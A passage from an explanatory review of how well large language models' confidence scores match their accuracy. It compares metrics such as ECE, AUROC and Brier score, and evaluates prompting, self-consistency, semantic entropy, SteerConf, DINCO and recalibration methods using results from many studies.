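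The probe had the worst ECE in the table but was by far the most useful. Alves and Vermeersch removed most of its error with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that preserves the order of the scores. The probe's ECE fell to 0.006, and its AUROC didn't change. Platt scaling also made the stated number well calibrated, but couldn't improve its poor resolution. These results don't show that probes always perform best, because they come from one small model and the probe had the advantage of training on graded answers to similar questions.

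AUROC covers the whole range of thresholds, so scores with the same AUROC can perform differently at a strict accuracy target. Alves and Vermeersch tested token confidence and three classifiers that judged an answer from the text alone. All four scores had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%, depending on how many errors were among the highest-scoring answers.

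The number of distinct values a confidence score takes also matters. The confidence stated with the answer took only 8 values across all 10,705 questions, which left few possible thresholds. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that recalibration can't fix this, because a score with four values offers four thresholds however well calibrated it is.

Some studies reduce the whole curve to the area under it, where lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to single errors at very high confidence, so two scores with equal accuracy and AUROC can have different areas. It proposes replacing risk with the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. For Correction B at 60% coverage, that is 6 errors in 100 questions instead of 6 in 60 answers.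 Accuracy and AUROC determine the area under the new curve. A single total still doesn't show how the system performs at the threshold someone plans to use, and coverage at a stated risk is easier to interpret. An answer of "I don't know" has no confidence value to place on the curve, so abstention needs separate scores.

### Correction and damage

The measures so far describe a model's confidence at one moment. To judge an intervention, it also helps to follow individual answers from before to after. Two rates do this for answers that were confident at the start:

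correction rate = confident wrong answers that lose their high confidence / all confident wrong answers

damage rate = confident right answers that lose their high confidence / all confident right answers

If an answer counts as confident at 80% or more, both rates are 100% under Correction A, because every answer falls to 60%. With a cutoff of 50%, both would be zero. Correction A's two rates are always equal because it treats right and wrong answers alike. Correction B has a correction rate of 34/40 = 85% and a damage rate of 6/60 = 10%. The difference between the rates shows how selective a method is. When all answers start at one confidence and end at one of two, AUROC is (1 + correction rate − damage rate) / 2, which again gives 0.875 for Correction B.

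Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a steering method in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. They had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve math problems and then say "yes" or "no" to whether it was confident. Without steering, it said "yes" 97.5% of the time. Among the answers it had said "yes" to, one version of the method changed the "yes" to "no" for 82.2% of the wrong answers and 10.8% of the right ones. A gentler version did so for 63.3% and 5.1%, respectively.

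ECE, which they calculated from the probability of "yes", fell from 21.9 points to 11.7 with the stronger version and to 9.2 with the gentler one. The gentler version therefore has the better ECE, but someone for whom a missed error would be very harmful might prefer the stronger one. Readers can see that choice in the two rates, and can also use them to compare quite different methods. For example, the cautionary prompt that Huang and colleagues tried on Qwen3-8B had rates of 74.8% and 34.8%, so it was much less selective.

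The usefulness of a method's flagging rates depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a method flags 85% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model got 60 of 100 answers right, the method would flag 34 wrong answers and 6 right ones. If the model got 90 right, the method would flag 8.5 wrong answers on average and 9 right ones. Studies should therefore report the counts alongside the rates.

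### Matching the measure to the use

Users who see "70% confident" next to an answer decide for themselves whether that is enough, and their thresholds differ. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, by Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), recommends the Brier score for decisions like these, where each case is decided separately and the evaluator doesn't know the threshold. The score is proportional to the average loss across all thresholds from 0 to 1. People rarely use some of those thresholds, so the paper also provides a version that averages only over a plausible range. Evaluations of confidence shown to users should report calibration error and resolution alongside the score, because users need numbers that are accurate and that differ between good and bad answers.

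Reviewers often have time to check only some of the answers. If they can check 40 of the 100 in the example, they will find 34 errors by starting with the answers that have the lowest confidence under Correction B. With the original model or Correction A, they have to choose at random and will find 16 on average. Only the order of the confidences matters here, so the inflated version of Correction B, which uses 99% and 80%, would work just as well. AUROC suits this use when the number of reviews is unknown or varies. When the number is known, counting the errors found in that many reviews is more direct. If the system instead refers every answer below a fixed confidence to a person, the level of confidence matters again. With a cutoff of 70%, for example, the system would refer none of the original model's answers.

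Automatic action requires a threshold, and the costs determine where it belongs. Suppose acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses four. Acting then pays off only if the chance of being right is above 80%. The total gain is a form of what medical researchers call net benefit:

net benefit = right answers acted on − 4 × wrong answers acted on

The original model's confidence is always 90%, so the system acts on all 100 answers and loses 100 units (60 − 160 = −100). With Correction A, confidence never reaches 80%, so the system does nothing and breaks even. With Correction B, it acts on 60 answers and gains 54 − 24 = 30 units. Lowering confidence uniformly prevents a large loss here, but it adds no information about any single answer, so AUROC stays at 0.5 and doesn't reflect the benefit. To gain anything from automation, the system needs confidence that separates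 right answers from wrong ones, which can be checked by measuring its coverage at the accuracy the task requires.

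## Does asking for confidence differently help?

Changing how a model is asked for its confidence is the easiest way to reduce overconfidence, because it needs only the model's text output and works on closed commercial models. The main objection is that a new prompt may lower every confidence score without making the scores better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) provided early support for this approach. It found that the chat models of the day often stated percentages that were better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities. Many of these models didn't provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated an answer's probability from its share of ten samples. The study therefore compared stated confidence with agreement among samples, not with token probabilities. For GPT-3.5, the model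 then behind ChatGPT, stated confidence had an ECE of 6.8 points on TriviaQA, compared with 14.0 for the sampled probabilities. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the figures were 38.9 and 45.1, so both measures were poorly calibrated.

Asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses, with a probability for each, lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 23.4 to 6.5 points on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Most of that improvement came from a change in the overall level of confidence. After the researchers rescaled the confidences with a fitted temperature, the Brier score on SciQ (lower is better) was 0.209 with four guesses and 0.214 with one. The score was slightly worse with four guesses on TriviaQA, and it clearly improved only on TruthfulQA, from 0.322 to 0.284.

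*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was still much too high. The five models tested mostly gave numbers between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE over eight question sets ranged from 18 points for GPT-4 to 52 for GPT-3, and even GPT-4 had an average AUROC of only 0.63.

Later models state more accurate confidence on easy questions, but their confidence can still be far too high on hard ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from each of two datasets. On NaturalQuestions, the model stated 77% confidence on average and got 74 questions right. On SimpleQA, which is harder, it stated 87% on average and got 31 right.

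### Reasoning before stating confidence

Reasoning step by step usually makes models more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if their stated confidence stays the same. The GPT-3.5 results of Xiong and colleagues fit this pattern. On the five question sets for which they give both figures, reasoning before answering lowered average ECE from 41 to 25 points, but AUROC was 0.56 either way.

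An improved ECE can be misleading. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, reasoning first lowered GPT-4's ECE from 31.0 to 6.4 points. But the model stated 100% confidence on every problem and got 93.6% of them right, so its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.5 and its confidence was useless for finding errors.

Tian and colleagues concluded that having the model reason first doesn't improve the calibration of its stated confidence. But in their most closely matched comparison, in which GPT-3.5 stated its confidence in a second message, reasoning lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by one to two points on each of the three datasets.

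The wording of a model's reasoning might also affect its confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven open models reason about 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning and measured the probability of the chosen option, which is token confidence, not a number that users would see. They then used regression to relate this confidence to how often each phrase of one to five words appeared in the reasoning. In a small version of DeepSeek-R1, "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, and "stuck" and "consider" with lower confidence. Many such phrases had little relation to accuracy.

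To test whether the phrases cause the confidence, the researchers told the models to avoid the five phrases that raised it most. ECE fell in six of the seven models, and AUROC rose in six. But telling the models to use the same phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the phrases cause overconfidence, since any change of prompt might have had a similar effect. The researchers got better evidence for the conclusion when they reduced the probability of the phrases during generation instead of changing the prompt. This lowered ECE in several models, though banning the phrases outright didn't do so consistently.

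The method also worked less well on new questions. Ozaki and colleagues took phrases from three question sets and had five models avoid them on two other sets. ECE fell for all five models, but AUROC also fell for three. For the small model Phi-4 mini, ECE fell by 13.1 points and AUROC by 0.176.

### Warnings against overconfidence

The instruction to avoid certain phrases apparently also mentioned overconfidence, which may explain much of its effect. In the main test, the instruction lowered Phi-4 mini's ECE from 28.5 to 12.8 points and raised its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71. Without the mention of overconfidence, what appears to be the same instruction lowered ECE only to 19.6 and raised AUROC only to 0.57. Nemotron and Qwen 2.5 showed a similar difference on both measures, and the larger Phi-4 showed one in AUROC only. For the other three models, leaving out the mention made little difference.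 This suggests that warning a model about overconfidence can improve token confidence in some models.

A mild warning barely changed the confidence that GPT-3.5 stated. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told the model that it was making important decisions and should avoid "giving a wrong answer with high confidence". Its mean confidence fell by less than two points on each of seven question sets. The opposite prompt, which warned against giving right answers with low confidence, also lowered the mean by up to 1.8 points, so the small drop may come from the longer prompt and not from the warning.

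Directly telling the model to give low confidence on almost all of its answers had a much larger effect, lowering mean confidence by 15 to 26 points.

On one task, telling GPT-3.5 to be very cautious lowered its confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. With a neutral prompt, it stated 100% confidence on object-counting questions and got about half of them right. With the cautious prompt, about 90% of the answers it gave at 100% confidence were right, compared with about 10% of those it gave at 10%. Its confidence therefore better separated right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC rose along with calibration. The paper reports AUROC for this prompt used by itself only on that task, so it is unclear how often asking for caution has this effect rather than lowering confidence on all answers alike.

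### When the answer seems to come from the user

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this on six open chat models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers placed the same answer either in the model's turn or in the user's turn and then asked how confident the model was in it. These are the two prompts for a stated percentage:

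| Part of the prompt | Answer in the model's turn | Answer in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Answer the following multiple-choice question" | "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" |
| Position of the answer | In a reply from the model | In the user's message, below the options |
| Request | "how confident are you that your answer is correct?" | "how confident are you that the answer is correct?" |

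The researchers also measured P(True) and had the models choose from seven expressions between "very low" and "very high", which they converted into numbers. On MMLU, models were 16 to 27 points more confident in answers from their own turn. The averages for the six models were:

| Signal | Extra confidence in "own" answers | ECE, model's turn → user's turn | Brier score, model's turn → user's turn |
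|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 28.8 → 19.0 | 0.297 → 0.208 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 60.8 → 42.9 | 0.547 → 0.352 |
| Words | 26.8 points | 50.1 → 24.0 | 0.433 → 0.181 |

To reduce overconfidence, the user or the software can paste the question and the model's answer into a new message and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This takes one more request and requires no access to the model's internals.

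The researchers found the same pattern on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options. Average ECE was 6 to 18 points lower with the answer in the user's turn, depending on the test and the signal. The effect nearly disappeared in some cases, such as for the larger Qwen3 model on GSM8K, where it was about one point or less. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model they tested, putting the answer in the user's turn lowered ECE on MMLU by 8 to 11 points. Its Brier score also improved, but the change was statistically significant only for confidence stated in words.

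Chat models also tend to agree with their users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers. Confidence was lower instead, so the effect was strong enough to outweigh any such tendency. But the prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may account for some of the effect.

The researchers supplied the models' "own" answers by placing each of the four options in the model's turn, one after another, and scoring the model's confidence in each. Only one option is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the options were in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's, so the models were still overconfident after the remedy.

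Scoring all four options also makes it harder to predict how much the remedy helps in ordinary use. The difference was largest for wrong options that models gave almost no confidence in the user's turn but up to 60% in their own. Models would rarely choose these options, so the remedy may help less with the answers they do choose.

The Brier score improved for all three signals, but this doesn't show whether discrimination improved. With one option in four right, a constant confidence of 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.188. On average, only confidence in words beat that, and only slightly, at 0.181. The two Qwen3 models did far better, scoring about 0.06, which is possible only if their ratings separated right options from wrong ones. With the answer in the model's turn, the same two models scored 0.48 and 0.49. Their ratings there may have separated the options equally well but all been too high.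 The paper reports no AUROC, which would be needed to check this.

Two older findings are consistent with the effect. Xiong and colleagues had models answer in one chat session and judge the answer in another. Of the prompts they tried on GPT-4, this one had the most consistent advantage. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was better calibrated when it stated its answer and confidence together than when it gave the answer in one turn and its confidence in the next. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 6.8 points with one turn and 13.1 with two. Neither study isolated the effect of the answer's position.

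### Estimating confidence without answering

Another way to keep an answer from inflating the model's confidence is to ask for the two separately, which Xu and colleagues call Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They show the model ten questions and ask it to "estimate how many you can answer correctly", from 0 to 10. In a separate prompt, they ask it to answer the same questions. They treat an estimate of 7 as 70% confidence and compare it with the share of questions the model gets right.

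They tested the method on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. The table shows the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level. These averages are calculated from the paper's individual results because the paper swaps the averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Its headline reduction of 58.4% for GPT-4o is therefore the result for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the reduction for GPT-4o is 43%.

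| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | One estimate after answering ten questions | One estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both use a single estimate for ten questions. Leaving out the answers lowered ECE in all three models.

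Much of the improvement for Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet came from lower confidence overall. Their estimates changed little with the difficulty of the questions, while GPT-4o's followed it more closely. Lower confidence helps on hard questions but makes calibration worse on easy ones. On college biology, where Llama-3-70B got 90% of the questions right, its ECE rose from 1.4 points to 17.1. GPT-4o also became underconfident on SimpleQA, where its confidence averaged 25% but it got 36% of the questions right. The paper gives an ECE of 6 points for that test, which must be a mistake, since ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

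Xu and colleagues report neither AUROC nor the Brier score. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not show a user which of the ten answers to check, because all ten share one number. It could still help someone decide whether to give a batch of questions to the model.

### Combining cautious and confident prompts

SteerConf, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses both the cautious prompts described above and their confident counterparts. It asks each question five times, with prompts that range from very cautious to very confident, and collects an answer and a stated confidence each time. It then combines three quantities:

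final confidence = mean confidence × agreement × stability

stability = 1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean confidence)

Agreement is the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. Stability is high when the stated confidence hardly changes from prompt to prompt. The idea is that when a model has good grounds for its answer, its stated confidence will stay about the same even if a prompt pushes for a higher or lower number.

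Suppose the five prompts about Glasgow Central Station produce confidences of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and four of the five replies give 1876. Mean confidence is 80%, agreement is 0.80, and the standard deviation of 14 points gives a stability of 0.85. The final confidence is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 54%.

Neither agreement nor stability can exceed 1, so SteerConf's final confidence can never be higher than the mean. Some of the reduction in ECE would therefore occur even if agreement and stability contained no information. SteerConf can also lower confidence too much when a model is already well calibrated. It raised the ECE of Llama 3 70B on business ethics questions from 7.8 to 13.6 points when the model reasoned before answering.

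But SteerConf also improved discrimination, which uniformly lowering confidence cannot do. Over seven question sets, with the models reasoning first, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5, from 0.58 to 0.77 for Llama 3 70B, and from 0.66 to 0.81 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's ECE also fell from 29.8 to 12.6 points.

The method lowers accuracy because of how it chooses the final answer. It takes the answer from the prompt whose position on the scale corresponds to the final confidence, even if most of the other replies disagree. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.4%. Most users would be better off taking the most common answer instead. When Zhou and colleagues did this, accuracy rose to 66.8%, ECE was almost the same at 12.9 points, and AUROC was slightly lower at 0.72.

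Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, tested the original version on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of math problems. They also reported the Brier score and compared SteerConf with simpler ways of using five replies. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and problem set, calculated from the paper's results:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
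|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral prompt | 59.9% | 37.3 | 0.372 | 0.60 |
| Agreement among five replies to the neutral prompt | 66.7% | 13.0 | 0.153 | 0.78 |
| Mean confidence over SteerConf's five prompts | 67.1% | 11.2 | 0.142 | 0.82 |
| SteerConf | 60.3% | 9.2 | 0.136 | 0.85 |

SteerConf improved all three confidence measures considerably over a single prompt. Its advantage over averaging the five stated confidences was much smaller and depended on the problems. Averaging had the better Brier score on both easier sets for all three models, while SteerConf's was better on the hardest set, where a strong reduction in confidence is most useful.

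SteerConf was also about seven points less accurate than averaging, which makes their AUROCs harder to compare. When the five replies disagree, SteerConf may choose a wrong answer that few of them support and give it low confidence. Such an error is easy to flag, so it can raise AUROC, but a majority vote might have avoided it. Agreement among replies to the neutral prompt alone raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.78, so most of the gain in discrimination came from asking five times and didn't require cautious or confident prompts.

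## Does comparing several answers help?

A model often gives different answers to the same question when its uncertainty is high, so agreement among repeated answers can serve as a confidence score. Researchers call this self-consistency.

### From ten replies to one number

Suppose the ten replies in the Glasgow Central Station example had these wordings:

| Reply | Times |
|---|---|
| "1876" | 3 |
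| "It opened in 1876" | 3 |
| "1879" | 2 |
| "It opened in 1879" | 1 |
| "1880" | 1 |

Grouped by year, 60% of the answers are 1876, 30% are 1879 and 10% are 1880. Comparing exact wordings would show only 30% agreement.

Ten replies give only a rough estimate of how often the model gives a particular answer. If the model answers "1876" 60% of the time in the long run, the share in ten replies has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. With 100 replies, it is about 5 points. But more replies reduce only this random error. If answers with a 60% share are right 40% of the time, the share overstates their accuracy by 20 points, however many replies the model gives.

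Semantic entropy uses the same replies but measures how widely they spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a language model check pairs of answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other. The simplest version then takes each group's share of the replies, p, and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

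For the ten replies above, this is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 1.50 and make the model look much less certain. The minimum is 0, when all the replies mean the same thing, and the maximum for ten replies is ln 10 = 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 here.

Entropy can change while agreement stays the same. If the four replies other than 1876 had all been 1879, agreement would still be 60%, but entropy would fall to 0.67. With four different years, it would rise to 1.23. Entropy also describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.90 whether the user sees 1876 or 1880. Measuring an overconfidence gap requires first using graded answers to convert entropy into a probability. Without that conversion, entropy can still rank questions by how likely the model is to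 get them wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open chat models and five question sets, with ten replies per question. It had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for P(True). Their main version also used token probabilities, but a version that only counted replies worked about as well.

Grouping sometimes goes wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly indicated that the model was uncertain.

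### Errors that come back every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one reply to the next. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. But samples from one model share its training, so a mistake the model has learned will appear in most or all of them.

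Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error. They drew 15 extra replies to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them meant the same as the original wrong answer. These are the average AUROCs for four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets, calculated from the paper's results:

| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
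|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect repeated errors almost by definition. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is as low as possible, so the error looks at least as certain as any right answer. The P(True) result is more informative because it shows that asking a model to judge its answer can catch some errors that repeating the question misses.

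How much this matters depends on how common repeated errors are. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found unanimous support for 4 of DeepSeek Flash's 9 errors on TriviaQA and 2 of Claude Sonnet 5's 8. Post-training may worsen the problem, since Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed close to chance in chat models.

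On hard questions, high agreement among a model's answers can be a weak sign that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a study in which 53 participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 replies per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's replies agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases when it reasoned step by step.

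The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. But Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, but were no more accurate. Some of the agreement came from where an option appeared in the list, which someone using the method could check by shuffling the options between replies.

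Reasoning reduces the number of errors a model makes, but the wrong answers that remain are more likely to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the same weights, and drew eight replies to each problem in five test sets. The main measure was the chance that two randomly chosen wrong replies to the same problem give the same answer. In the Glasgow example, six of the seven wrong replies give 1876 and one gives 1880, so this chance is (6 × 5) / (7 × 6) = 71%.

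Turning reasoning on raised the figure in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 points. The models got different problems wrong with and without reasoning, which could have distorted the comparison, but the increase was similar on problems they often got wrong in both modes. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the replies were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore left fewer errors, but asking again was less likely to expose them.

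Asking a different model can help catch errors that the first model makes repeatedly. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly made an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But answers from different models are not fully independent evidence. In an exploratory test, Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

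### Testing an answer against its rivals

Repeated answers show what a model tends to say, but not whether it would accept a different answer just as readily. In the experiment that placed answers in the model's or the user's turn, the model's confidence in a question's four options added up to far more than 100%. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses this kind of excess to correct the model's confidence.

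In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate the idea with the birth year of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model gives 90% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confidence in 1990. Only one year can be right, but the confidences add up to 180%. Dividing each by 1.8 gives a normalized confidence of 50%.

Their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), has five steps:

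1. The model answers the question.
2. It generates rival answers, called distractors. With open models, the software searches for the most probable alternatives. With text access only, it asks the model for a list.
3. The model gives its confidence in each answer in a separate request, as P(True) or a percentage.
4. A small language model checks which answers imply or contradict each other, and the software divides the confidence in the original answer by the weighted total.
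5. The software averages the result with the agreement among several sampled answers.

The formulas are

normalized confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ × dᵢ)

final confidence = ½ × agreement + ½ × normalized confidence

Here c₀ is the confidence in the original answer and cᵢ the confidence in rival i. The weight uᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that each rival, including i itself, implies rival i, so two rivals with the same meaning count half each. The weight dᵢ is the probability that the rival and the original answer contradict each other, averaged over both orders of comparison.

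One of the paper's examples shows why the weights are needed. When asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, Qwen3-8B answered "a gun" with 100% confidence. It also gave 100% to "a bomb", 99% to "a jar of pickles" and 100% to "a jar of pickled gherkins". The two pickle answers counted about half each, and "a secret weapon" counted very little because it hardly contradicts "a gun". The weighted total of 5.91 reduced the confidence in "a gun" to 17%. The reference answer is "a machine gun", so the method arguably penalized a correct answer.

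Like SteerConf's formula, normalization can only lower confidence, so a lower ECE alone is weak evidence that comparing rival answers helps. Better evidence comes from a test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, where Qwen3-8B's total confidence across ten candidate answers was higher on average when its answer was wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute this to "suggestibility", the model's tendency to accept any claim in the prompt when it knows little about the subject.

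They tested DINCO with five open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA, and with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder SimpleQA. Agreement used ten samples, while DINCO used five samples and five rivals. The table shows averages over the models, calculated from the paper's results:

| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
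| P(True) | 25.4 | 0.258 | 0.79 | 47.8 | 0.471 | 0.63 |
| Ten guesses with confidences in one reply | 29.3 | 0.315 | 0.68 | 43.7 | 0.424 | 0.60 |
| Token probability of the answer | 17.2 | 0.215 | 0.79 | 18.1 | 0.216 | 0.79 |
| Agreement | 19.3 | 0.229 | 0.77 | 19.5 | 0.232 | 0.75 |
| DINCO | 10.1 | 0.161 | 0.85 | 8.9 | 0.179 | 0.77 |
| DINCO, text access only | – | – | – | 12.0 | 0.225 | 0.65 |

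When token probabilities were available, DINCO had the best ECE and Brier score on both tests. It also improved AUROC on TriviaQA, which uniformly lowering confidence can't do. Asking for ten guesses in one reply did much worse. The paper suggests this is because a model writing all the numbers together can make them add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that separate requests expose.

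The case for DINCO is much weaker with text access only. Its ECE on SimpleQA was still lower than that of plain agreement, but its AUROC was ten points lower and its Brier score about the same. One example may show why. GPT-4.1 was asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia (the correct answer is three). When asked about each number from 1 to 10 separately, it stated 100% confidence in eight and 80% in the other two. If a model accepts nearly every rival answer, the normalized confidence depends mostly on how many rivals there are.

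DINCO was also better calibrated than agreement among many more answers. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, DINCO's ECE was 9.7 points when limited to ten calls, compared with 23.6 for agreement among ten answers. Using 100 answers barely improved the ECE for agreement. The result covers one small model on one question set, but it fits the earlier point that more samples can't correct a model's bias toward a wrong answer.

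In longer texts, DINCO mainly improved calibration. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had two small models write biographies of 183 people and scored each factual claim separately. Compared with agreement, DINCO lowered ECE from 16.2 to 7.6 points for Qwen3-8B and from 19.7 to 17.2 for Gemma-3-4B, but AUROC hardly changed.

DINCO still can't detect an error that the model makes consistently and with high confidence. If the model wrongly answers 1876 every time and gives almost no confidence to any other year, both halves of the formula stay close to 100%.

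### Options that include the right answer

Another study appears to show an even larger benefit from rival answers. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, had nine models answer questions from three datasets with and without answer options. Each set of options contained the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini, and the prompt guaranteed that one option was correct. These are the averages for the nine models, calculated from the paper's results:

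| Dataset | Accuracy, without → with options | ECE, without → with options |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 11.9% → 53.1% | 69.9 → 26.6 |
| FaVIQ | 42.6% → 68.7% | 47.7 → 18.5 |
| TriviaQA | 78.9% → 87.4% | 13.0 → 7.4 |

A user can't use this as a remedy, because whoever writes the options must already know the right answer. The options also make the questions much easier, since a model can eliminate wrong ones and even random guessing gets a quarter right. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose by 41 points and ECE fell by 43, so nearly all of the drop in ECE could have come from better answers, with little change in confidence.

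GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA support this reading. With answer options, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 45.0 to 3.7 points. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most about 80% without options and at least about 70% with them. Confidence therefore fell by at most roughly ten points, while accuracy rose by 38.

On TriviaQA, the options raised GPT-4o's ECE from 7.1 to 8.3 points and GPT-4 Turbo's from 2.5 to 4.8. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence on easy questions, but this can't fully explain the GPT-4o result. With options, GPT-4o got 4.5% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.5 of the 8.3 points, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

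The study is relevant to tasks that come with a complete list of options. For other tasks, a model has to generate its own alternatives, as in DINCO, and the right answer may not be among them.

### What the extra calls cost

The table compares how many model calls each method needs to produce one answer and its confidence. The figure for DINCO is counted from the method's steps and includes one answer, five more samples, one list of rival answers and six requests for confidence.

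| Method | Calls per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 1 | Text |
| Answer pasted into a new message | 2 | Text |
| SteerConf | 5 | Text |
| Agreement among ten replies | 10 | Text |
| Semantic entropy from ten replies | 10, plus comparisons of meaning | Text |
| DINCO with five samples and five rivals | About 13 | Text, but better with token probabilities |

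The paper's budget of ten for DINCO counts the samples and rivals but not the requests for confidence. Those requests are short, so the number of calls overstates DINCO's extra computation. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test with Qwen3-8B, DINCO used 32% more computation than measuring agreement among ten replies, while measuring agreement among 100 replies used 7.6 times as much as DINCO. Generating and judging each rival in the same conversation reduced the extra computation to 10%, but average AUROC on TriviaQA across four models fell from 0.85 to 0.82.

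Long answers take more computation because each claim needs its own check. To apply semantic entropy to biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split them into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting the entropy from the model's activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

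## Can stated confidence be corrected from graded examples?

Recalibration is mostly one-time work, whereas comparing several answers takes extra model calls for every question. Someone grades a sample of answers, and a short calculation relates the model's confidence to its accuracy. The software then corrects each new confidence score without extra model calls.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

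Temperature scaling divides a model's token scores by one number, the temperature. If the scores of two options differ by 3, a temperature of 2 lowers the preferred option's probability from 0.95 to 0.82. Researchers usually choose the temperature that minimizes the average of −ln p over the graded questions, where p is the probability of the correct option.

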